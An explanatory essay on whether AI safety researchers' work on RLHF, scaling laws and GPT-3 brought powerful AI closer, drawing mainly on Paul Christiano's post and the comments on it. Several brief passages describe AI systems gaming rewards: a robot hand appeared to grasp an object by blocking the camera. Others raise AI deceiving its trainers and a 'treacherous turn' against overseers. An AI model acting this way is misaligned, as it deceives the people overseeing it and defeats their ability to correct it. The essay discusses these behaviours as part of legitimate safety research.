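# Did AI safety researchers speed up AI? Their own accounts, and how far to trust them

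## What was the safety work that ended up advancing AI?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to prevent serious harm from systems that do not. Between 2017 and 2022, safety researchers, most of them at OpenAI, helped develop several of the methods behind today's AI. They trained systems on human judgments, measured how language models improve as they grow, and built GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Some of them left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Critics, former colleagues and the researchers themselves have since argued about whether this work brought powerful AI closer, and whether it was right to do it.

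An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, as distinct from how safely or reliably it does what people want. Alignment is the work of making AI behave as people want. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, usually "powerful AI", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Acceleration means bringing about more capable AI earlier than it would otherwise have come.

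### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: the program tries actions, and training makes the actions that earn a reward more likely. Someone must first write the reward as a formula, which is easy for a game that keeps score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. If the formula is badly written, the program can earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a way around this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Instead of writing a formula, they asked people to choose between short video clips.

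This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One of the tasks was to get a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the training went in three steps:

1. The robot moves, at first at random. A person watches two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the person's choices.
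3. Reinforcement learning trains the robot's controller to earn high scores from the reward model. New clips go to the person, and the cycle repeats.

A simple formula connects the scores to the choices in step 2. If clips A and B have total scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that the person picks A is about 73%. If the person picks B, training raises B's score relative to A's. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

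The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. On eight standard robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well after 700 comparisons as one that had the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in one game, Qbert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level. In an early warning about the method, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the evaluators as if it were grasping the object.

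Christiano and colleagues gave both safety and usefulness as purposes in their introduction. They cited concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values, and wrote that conveying people's real objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They also wrote that handling tasks without a clear reward "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". OpenAI and DeepMind stressed safety when they presented the work. OpenAI credited its safety team, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduced the work by referring to DeepMind's technical safety team.

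The basic idea predated the paper by Christiano and colleagues. They listed ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and described their main contribution as making the approach work with modern deep learning and on much harder tasks.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

The next step was to apply human feedback to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work at OpenAI, recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he and a colleague, Alec Radford, built a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and in 2018 started a larger team to fine-tune language models on human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure for working with large language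 models, because colleagues were developing GPT-2 at the same time.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet it could write coherent paragraphs and make rough attempts at translating and summarizing. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, announced that OpenAI was withholding the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations at scale.

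A staged release followed, with a small version at once, a 345-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. This was meant to give people time to study each version before the next came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), again with Clark as a co-author, sets out the reasoning and the timeline.

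In its original announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the results, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. It also wrote that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control work in the area without slowing AI as a whole.

Irving's team published its first result in September 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to a version of GPT-2, using passages of text instead of video clips. After 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue a story in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries needed 60,000 comparisons and were less successful, because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The paper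 called learning rewards from language "a key to making RL [reinforcement learning] practical and safe for real-world tasks".

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The other line of work was about how much language models improve as they grow. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. They tracked the loss, a measure of error that is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next.

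The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws. For a developer who spends computing power, or compute, in the most efficient way, the curve is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the compute used in training and C₀ a constant. Multiply C by ten and the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89: an 11% drop. A hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21%. To halve the loss a developer would need roughly a million times the compute. Each gain is costly, but what mattered for planning was that the gains were predictable. The curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a company could estimate from small, cheap runs what a large one would achieve.

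Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. They advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only about 1.9 times as much text, which favored very large models. By 2023 that advice had changed. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, a published conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, Dario Amodei gave a rule under which model and data each grow by the square root of the increase in compute, or about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase.

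A scaling law of this kind is a curve that researchers fit to experiments. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) wrote that such laws had substantially guided progress, although no theory could predict their exponents for modern language models. They offered a first theory that does so for cases where data is the bottleneck. A falling loss also doesn't guarantee progress on any particular task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that as models grow, some abilities improve steadily while others level off or get worse.

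*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested the prediction in May 2020 with GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, and was trained with roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. On a set of trivia questions it scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples, which beat systems trained specially for such questions. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

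The stated purpose was to make language models more generally useful. Brown and colleagues wanted to remove the need for thousands of labeled examples for every new task, and noted that people manage with a brief instruction. They concluded that models of this size could become "an important ingredient" in building adaptable, general-purpose language systems. They discussed misuse, bias and energy consumption at length. But unlike the researchers who wrote the papers on human feedback, neither they nor Kaplan and colleagues gave the safety of future, more powerful AI as a reason for the work in their abstracts or introductions. Amodei has since made a safety argument for working with capable models, telling Midha that the best solutions to many safety problems involve AI itself.

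### From the departures to ChatGPT

Soon after GPT-3, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, paid access to its models. Christiano had taken over the human-feedback team after Irving left for DeepMind. In September 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to summaries with larger models and more careful supervision of the people comparing the summaries. In one of the Reddit posts to be summarized, a young man asked for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. A model trained only to imitate human summaries wrote that he was going on a date with a girl he had met a few days earlier. The model trained on human feedback included that it was his first date, that they would be cycling, that he was nervous and that he wanted tips.

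Across the whole test, people preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times the size, the figure was 43%. The training also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything it has scored before. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods were "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems".

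On December 29, 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. Several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Its founders included Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Jack Clark. They planned on a large scale from the beginning. Midha recalled that Amodei and Brown telephoned about the new company, and that Amodei said it needed $500 million. Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 to return to theoretical work. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over Christiano's team.

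That team's work reached paying customers as InstructGPT. GPT-3 often continued a prompt when the user wanted an answer, because it was trained to predict text, not to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written (supervised fine-tuning), then used comparisons and reinforcement learning much as in the earlier papers. People preferred the resulting model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%.

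Ouyang and colleagues said their motive was "to increase the positive impact of large language models". They presented the work as alignment research, and part of their reasoning was commercial. Alignment training can make a model worse at some tasks, which they called an "alignment tax", and they argued that developers might not adopt a method if performance fell too much. By this reasoning, a safety technique had to leave the product at least as useful as before. They also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

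On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model trained with RLHF that anyone could use through a web page. Amodei, who calls himself a co-inventor of RLHF, was by then running a competitor. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he thought a team under John Schulman had built ChatGPT. Schulman, an OpenAI researcher, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and had earlier developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used.

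The author lists and notes on contributions show how far the two lines of work overlapped:

| Work | Parts played by the people in this history |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017: human preferences | Christiano, Leike, Brown and Amodei were authors |
| OpenAI, 2019: GPT-2 announcement | Amodei and Clark were authors |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019: human feedback on GPT-2 | Brown, Amodei, Christiano and Irving were authors |
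| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: scaling laws | Kaplan and McCandlish led; Brown worked on the model code; Amodei gave guidance |
| Brown and colleagues, 2020: GPT-3 | Amodei designed and led the research; Brown and Mann built and trained the models; Kaplan and McCandlish predicted the gains from scale; Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts; the authors thanked Irving and Christiano for early discussions of scaling |
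| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020: summaries | Christiano led the team; Amodei was an author |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022: InstructGPT | Leike was one of two team leads; Schulman and Christiano were authors |

Amodei and Brown worked on both scaling and human feedback. The table lists Kaplan, McCandlish and Mann only for scaling, and Leike and Schulman only for human feedback, so a judgment about one line of work does not necessarily apply to everyone listed.

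### Three separate claims

People often mix up three claims about these researchers that need separate evidence: that they contributed to AI progress, that it happened sooner because of them, and that their work was worth it.

Contribution is the easiest to establish. The table provides most of the evidence, although an author list cannot show how much each person's work mattered. People can also advance a field without writing papers, by raising money for it or drawing attention to it.

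"It happened sooner because of me" is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, paper or company. Nobody can observe what would have happened. Much depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same work, and there are hints both ways. Other researchers had studied learning from human rankings for years before 2017, and OpenAI itself expected others to be able to reproduce GPT-2. But the 2017 paper got the method working on tasks far harder than any before it, and GPT-3 was ten times larger than its predecessors. The answer also depends on what was sped up. Bringing a popular chatbot forward by a year need not bring powerful AI forward by a year, because rivals might have caught up in the meantime or a chip shortage might have limited progress anyway.

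Whether the work was worth it depends on how much, if at all, it sped AI up, what people did with the methods, and how much harm a shorter timeline does. Someone could accept that the work sped AI up and still defend it by arguing that what safety researchers learned outweighed the time they lost, or think the effect was tiny and still regret the work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes his part in the work, guesses that it may have brought powerful AI a few days closer, and stands by his decision to do it. A critic could accept his description of his part but dispute the estimate of a few days, and could reject his defense even if that estimate were right.

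## What does the inventor of RLHF say his work did?

Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. It is the most detailed public assessment of RLHF's effects by anyone who helped develop it. Christiano explained why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, answered people who thought the work had done more harm than good, and wrote that he still stood behind it. He made his most important concessions in the comments, and his numbers are in a footnote added much later.

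Christiano was worried about AI. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made humanity's future 10 to 20% worse on average across possible outcomes. But he thought powerful AI was probably decades away. He gave a 5 to 10% chance that within ten years AI would greatly speed up most human work and begin taking over most jobs, and about a 50% chance of this happening within forty years.

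### Why he worked on human feedback

Christiano's case starts from a view he has held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble and perhaps to fail completely. Consequences are hard to judge, and a capable system might behave well until it was strong enough to take control, when it would be too late to correct it. Safety researchers call the second problem a treacherous turn.

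Before 2017 few people wanted to discuss such problems, because most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought the approach was impractical. Human judgments are expensive, and they doubted anyone could collect enough of them. Many alignment researchers agreed. Christiano wanted to show it could be done, so that people would start working on what came after. He considered a cheaper demonstration in which a program would stand in for the human judge. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive, and the simulated backflip was one result.

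Christiano gave several reasons why a basic solution had to come first. He said warnings about the limits of RLHF would not persuade many people before anyone had built it or seen it fail, especially when existing models misbehaved in many ordinary ways. He also said researchers learn more from a working system than from arguments about an imaginary one. The uncertainties were huge, he thought, and the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously.

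Christiano also thought building RLHF would show which other research was worth doing. In his view, much earlier alignment work was useful only if learning from human feedback took too much data. In a comment he gave the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out what people want by watching what they do. Its main advantage in many cases is that it needs less data, but he expected it to guess people's preferences worse than RLHF does. That advantage matters less now that 900 comparisons are enough to teach a backflip.

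His last reason was that the work built practical skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that engineers build complicated things in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky dismissed were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges. He thought that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, they would have little idea how to put their own proposals into practice.

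### Debate and amplification

Christiano also defended RLHF by saying that its components could be used in more ambitious methods, which are meant for cases where a person can't judge an AI's work without help.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a person decides which has won. Suppose one system claims that a long program is safe, and the other that it will delete the user's files. The second can point to the line that deletes them, and the person only has to check that line. Training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, so that both systems learn to be honest even about things the person could not have worked out alone.

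In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI and combines their answers. To check a long book, for example, the person might give each copy one chapter. Developers then train a new AI to produce by itself the answers that the person and the copies reached together. Copies of the new AI help the person answer harder questions, and the process repeats.

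Recursive reward modeling is a related method in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next system. Jan Leike worked on it and on RLHF during four years at DeepMind, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

All these methods require an AI to learn from judgments that are slow and expensive to collect, and RLHF addresses that problem. A reward model can learn to predict who will win a debate much as it learned to predict which clip looked more like a backflip. Christiano therefore saw RLHF as a first stage. He aimed to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later wrote that both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

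Leike's plans in 2023 give some independent support to the idea that later work would use these parts. Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team at OpenAI, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that it is easier to check a bug somebody has pointed out than to find every bug in a program. He said developers could therefore use RLHF to train an assistant that finds bugs, and then use the assistant to help people judge a system that writes complicated code. This fits Christiano's hope, although six years after the first paper Leike was still describing it as a research direction.

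### How much he thinks he sped AI up

The original post gave no estimate of time. Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because companies could get much of the same benefit in other ways. He also gave a general reason to expect safety research to add little to capabilities. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many people are already working on something.

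Readers took very different things from this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed it at length in the comments, and the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen also responded to it. Christiano added the footnote in reaction to these different readings, long after he had written the post. It covers his part in both RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and gives three figures:

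- He was probably among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10.
- He made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster during those years.
- He may have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Christiano called these wild guesses and showed no calculation. The second and third figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years (1,461 days) is a little over four days. This suggests that he was mainly counting the progress gained in those four years and added little for the money and people that ChatGPT later drew into the field.

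He also considered public attention, and wrote that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week did no major harm and might even have been good. He reasoned that the world would lose only what it would have done about AI risk in that week, and in 2018 people were doing very little. He was more critical of ChatGPT's release, and wrote in a comment that it was reasonable to see this as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". But he denied that anyone should credit the release with $10 billion of extra investment.

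A few tenths of a percent is a lot for one person. If each of the top 100 people had made progress 0.3% faster, their effects would add up to about 30%, and people near the top of the list presumably sped it up by more than 0.3%. The effects may not simply add up, though, because several people can each be necessary for the same result. Christiano acknowledged in the footnote that "in some sense this is a big acceleration" and that it would be wrong to write it off as "not that important", which significantly corrects the tone of the original post. He still thought that people overestimated how much RLHF changes a model's behavior compared with the training methods that developers would otherwise have used.

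The figures cover only Christiano's work, both on RLHF and on language models, so they are not an estimate for RLHF as a whole. Geoffrey Irving's team, Amodei's work on scaling and the people who turned RLHF into a product would all need separate estimates.

### Objections he rejects

Some critics argue that safety researchers should have held RLHF back because it makes AI more profitable. Christiano replied that it does little to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous and speeds up AI development only indirectly, by making AI more useful. He compared holding it back to lobbying against improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful and unpopular. The tactic might lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm they do. He also thought that much of the time gained by holding RLHF back would be lost later, when people discovered what AI could already do and rushed to catch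 up.

Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, since it trains models to avoid whatever looks bad to the people judging them. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object was an early case. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use deliberately weak judges and have stronger ones check their decisions. In his view, RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of an AI misleading its overseers. He also expected that companies without RLHF would have used cruder fixes rather than looked for deeper solutions.

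Christiano thought that training models to imitate people was probably no safer than training them to earn high ratings, if the resulting models were equally useful. Some people in the safety community think imitation is safer, and Christiano said he was uncertain and that the question needed experiments. He argued that if RLHF did have special dangers, people would have to understand them to avoid them, because it was unrealistic to hope that nobody else would think of using RLHF.

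Christiano treated one objection as potentially the most damaging, that no method of this general kind can align powerful AI. He wrote that if this is right, it is a strong argument against RLHF, because most of RLHF's benefits are not real. He was not convinced, because almost all the arguments for failure apply to AI that is already beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He also thought that RLHF might be open to fundamental improvements.

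Much of the dispute about whether the work was worthwhile is about how likely the approach is to succeed. Someone who is almost certain it will fail sees hardly any benefit to justify the lost days, while someone who gives it an even chance may think it was worth losing a few.

### What he concedes

When asked in the comments about his reasons, Christiano gave an argument against the value of his work that he found compelling. Most of the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models.

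He called this his "big miscalculation". He had expected debate, and methods that break up tasks, such as amplification, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about a hundred.

This weakens one of his main reasons for starting early, because a first stage is worth less if the second can't begin for years. It also means his research program depended on much larger language models, which people worried about acceleration would have liked to delay. His other reasons are less affected, since researchers could still learn from RLHF's failures and gain practical experience while they waited for bigger models.

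Christiano also told his critics that the "big argument for negative impact" comes from safety-minded people helping to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". He said this was a more interesting disagreement, but did not say that the argument succeeds.

But the two kinds of work shared people and infrastructure at OpenAI, and Christiano's footnote combines them in a single estimate. Even if the real damage came from training language models, some of it could be traced to the people who developed RLHF. When a commenter wrote that GPT and RLHF had both begun as alignment strategies, Christiano replied that this was false.

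The same commenter suggested that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano disagreed, because "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He pointed out that, by the same logic, scaling up language models would be harmless.

In another exchange, the commenter compared experiments that deliberately produce dangerous behavior in AI systems to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano thought most of the experiments he had in mind carried little risk, but some carried a real one, such as training a model on tasks close to dangerous ones to see how capable it is. He added that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work, because they become attached to it and because those who take up a line of research tend to be the ones who worry about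 it least. He therefore favored outside accountability and oversight. The same two biases could affect a researcher's guess about how much his own past work sped up AI.

### When RLHF research counts as alignment research

Christiano did not defend all work on RLHF. At the start of the post he rejected "a vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. He wrote that research needs an argument that it helps with an important kind of failure, and that improving or studying RLHF does not automatically meet that standard.

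He listed several kinds of work that would. One is making models reliable in situations that developers can't reproduce in training, or where even very rare failures are unacceptable. Another is getting correct answers to questions that human judges can't easily check. He was also interested in cases where a model seems to know something it doesn't tell its users. Ordinary falsehoods could count too, if researchers could clearly identify them as alignment failures.

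Finally, he wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of the failures they feared. They could put a weak AI under an even weaker overseer and see whether it behaved well for a long time, then overpowered the overseer once it could. Christiano thought such an example would convince most machine-learning researchers that a stronger AI might do the same to a stronger overseer. It would also give them something to practice on.

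By this standard, making a chatbot more pleasant is not enough to make a project safety research. Christiano expected even the work he favored to keep making AI more useful, and so to face the same objections as before. He "tentatively" thought it would still do more good than harm.

Official descriptions tend to be simpler. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In its profile of him, NIST credited him with pioneering work on RLHF, which it called a foundational technique for AI safety.

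### What he told Dwarkesh Patel

In October 2023, Christiano discussed the question again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that RLHF had helped create ChatGPT, which must have brought billions of dollars into AI, and asked whether it had been worth it.

Christiano answered that slower AI development would, on balance, be quite good. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, but much less harm than an equal speed-up of AI as a whole, because it had also led governments and the public to start preparing. He still thought alignment work did more good than harm, because it would significantly reduce the risk of AI taking over before it sped AI up by a year. He mentioned a year only to give a sense of scale, and did not repeat or revise the figure of a few days in his footnote.

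Talking to Patel, Christiano was more willing than in the post to describe alignment as part of what makes AI powerful. He compared AI technology to a basket that contains some raw abilities and some methods for getting the AI to do what people want. Anyone who improves those methods lowers the risk that AI will act against its makers, but also helps the technology work, and so contributes to its other harms. An authoritarian ruler, for instance, now needs the cooperation of many people, and could need fewer if AI systems reliably followed orders. If alignment were bad enough, he said, people would not build AI systems. But he did not conclude that researchers should stop working on it. He said that someone who wants less AI should first take other things out of the basket, such as computing power or the most powerful models, because giving up alignment is one of the ways of gaining safety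 that sacrifices the most.

Patel was puzzled that slowing AI down is supposed to be good because it leaves more time for alignment, when alignment work itself speeds AI up. Christiano replied that alignment work could be a net loss only if the world is also using the extra time in other ways, for example to pass laws or to prepare for misuse by governments.

That argument works for alignment research as a whole but not for individual projects. If a paper saves alignment researchers a month of work but brings powerful AI two months closer, they have lost a month overall, even if nobody else was using that time. So we can't use the argument to decide whether a particular project, such as RLHF, was worth doing.

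Later in the conversation, Patel asked how to choose theoretical problems that turn out to matter in practice. Christiano was modest about RLHF as an example, saying it was a simple idea that he had expected somebody to develop at some point, so his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He meant that RLHF itself arrived sooner, not that powerful AI did. He contrasted it with his project at the time, which was to find mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. He thought that project was unusual enough that it might never happen without the people working on it. According to his website, Christiano still directs the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded, and is a technical adviser to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

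### What his co-authors have said

Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, has been more enthusiastic. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2023 to name the biggest successes in technical AI safety, he chose RLHF. He said that it had "put alignment on the map" and shown that alignment research could improve real products. Christiano had treated RLHF's commercial usefulness as a possible downside and argued that the downside was small, whereas Leike called its commercial impact "really good". He explained that work on aligning superintelligence is very abstract and that researchers can spend years on it without measurable progress. With RLHF, anyone could notice the difference by trying a model before and after, which in his view showed that the field deserved investment.

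The two defenses are hard to reconcile. Leike's depends on RLHF having made an obvious difference to products, but the more obvious the difference, the more likely RLHF attracted money and users to AI, and Christiano's defense depends partly on that effect having been modest. However, Leike was answering a question about successes, and he did not discuss in that answer whether RLHF had brought powerful AI closer.

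Leike said RLHF works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and he did not expect that to last as AI systems took on harder tasks. It teaches a system to avoid mistakes that people would notice, but developers want it to avoid all mistakes. At the time he was co-leading Superalignment, an OpenAI project to find better methods within four years. He also had doubts about how fast companies were deploying language models. In March 2023 he had publicly asked whether it was wise to build such an immature technology into the whole economy, although he told 80,000 Hours that he was fundamentally an optimist about technology.

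Comparable public accounts are hard to find from Irving or from Ryan Lowe, who led the effort to turn the human feedback research into a product. Irving's would be especially useful. Christiano recalled that he and Irving both considered language models the most important area for studying RLHF, but that Irving had more conviction and built the team. Christiano believes the better argument for harm concerns safety researchers who trained language models. If so, Irving was closer than Christiano to the decision that matters most.

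## How much did human feedback contribute to ChatGPT's success?

If RLHF made ChatGPT a success, the people who developed RLHF share responsibility for the investment and competition that followed. In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and that most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

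The evidence mostly favors Christiano on the quality of a typical answer. Habryka has a better case on very bad answers, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

### What changed after GPT-3

Taken literally, Habryka's claim is wrong. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI replaced the base model (the model before any fine-tuning). ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. AIwire (2022) reported that this series was trained on a mixture of text and code.

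OpenAI trained ChatGPT by applying the InstructGPT methods to new data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies, which OpenAI used to train a reward model. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, later described the method as similar to InstructGPT's, with some conversational data added. ChatGPT was also free for anyone to use, whereas OpenAI had not marketed its earlier models to the general public.

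The effect of the chat interface is hard to separate from that of the training, because RLHF also affected how pleasant the interface was to use. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's answers direct, conversational and well formatted, so that people could use it every day.

### The InstructGPT comparisons

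Ouyang and colleagues provide the cleanest test, because all their models started from GPT-3 and nobody's opinion depended on a new interface. But the GPT-3 that lost to a far smaller InstructGPT had no fine-tuning at all, so that result can't tell us how much of the improvement came from RLHF and how much from supervised fine-tuning. For that, we need the comparison with a supervised model of the same size:

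| Model compared with the largest InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' written answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% |

If RLHF had added nothing to supervised fine-tuning, the third figure would be about 50%. The percentages come from separate comparisons, so small differences between them mean little.

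The 73% may overstate the advantage of RLHF itself, because InstructGPT also benefited from more human work. The supervised model learned from example answers to about 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT started from a supervised model and then learned from rankings on another 33,000 prompts. For each of these, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gave up to 36 pairs to compare. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by paying for more written answers instead.

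That would have had limits. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that writing an example of every desired behavior would be extremely slow and expensive, and that adding more examples can help less after some tens of thousands. The choice of examples also matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained two models, each on about a million examples from a different public collection, and both did worse than the model trained on the contractors' answers. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

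RLHF also took little compute. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. They recommended investing in alignment over larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. Christiano, a co-author, said ten months later that RLHF mattered little commercially, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusions.

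However, these were customers of a service for developers, and only about 8% of their requests were for chat. The results show that RLHF improved the answers, but they don't show how many people would have used a chatbot without it.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Two models that OpenAI sold in 2022 come closer to the comparison we want. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* reported that both started from GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that reviewers had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

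Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year agreed, and thought the big step had been from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in dialogue and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out, but admitted that poor prompts might have made text-davinci-002 look worse than it was.

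The two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available at the time, so models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. One commenter suggested OpenAI could also have used other new techniques to improve text-davinci-003.

A more basic problem with using this pair to judge human feedback is that reviewers' ratings helped to train both models, since text-davinci-002 imitated the outputs that people liked best. The small difference between them is evidence that reinforcement learning added little, but we can't infer from it how good a model would have been without any ratings.

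InstructGPT had been on sale since January 2022 without causing a sensation, but this doesn't rule out RLHF as an explanation for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI's index of its models listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as trained by imitating highly rated answers. OpenAI began selling text-davinci-003, the first of these models trained with full RLHF, only days before it released ChatGPT.

### Bing's "Sydney"

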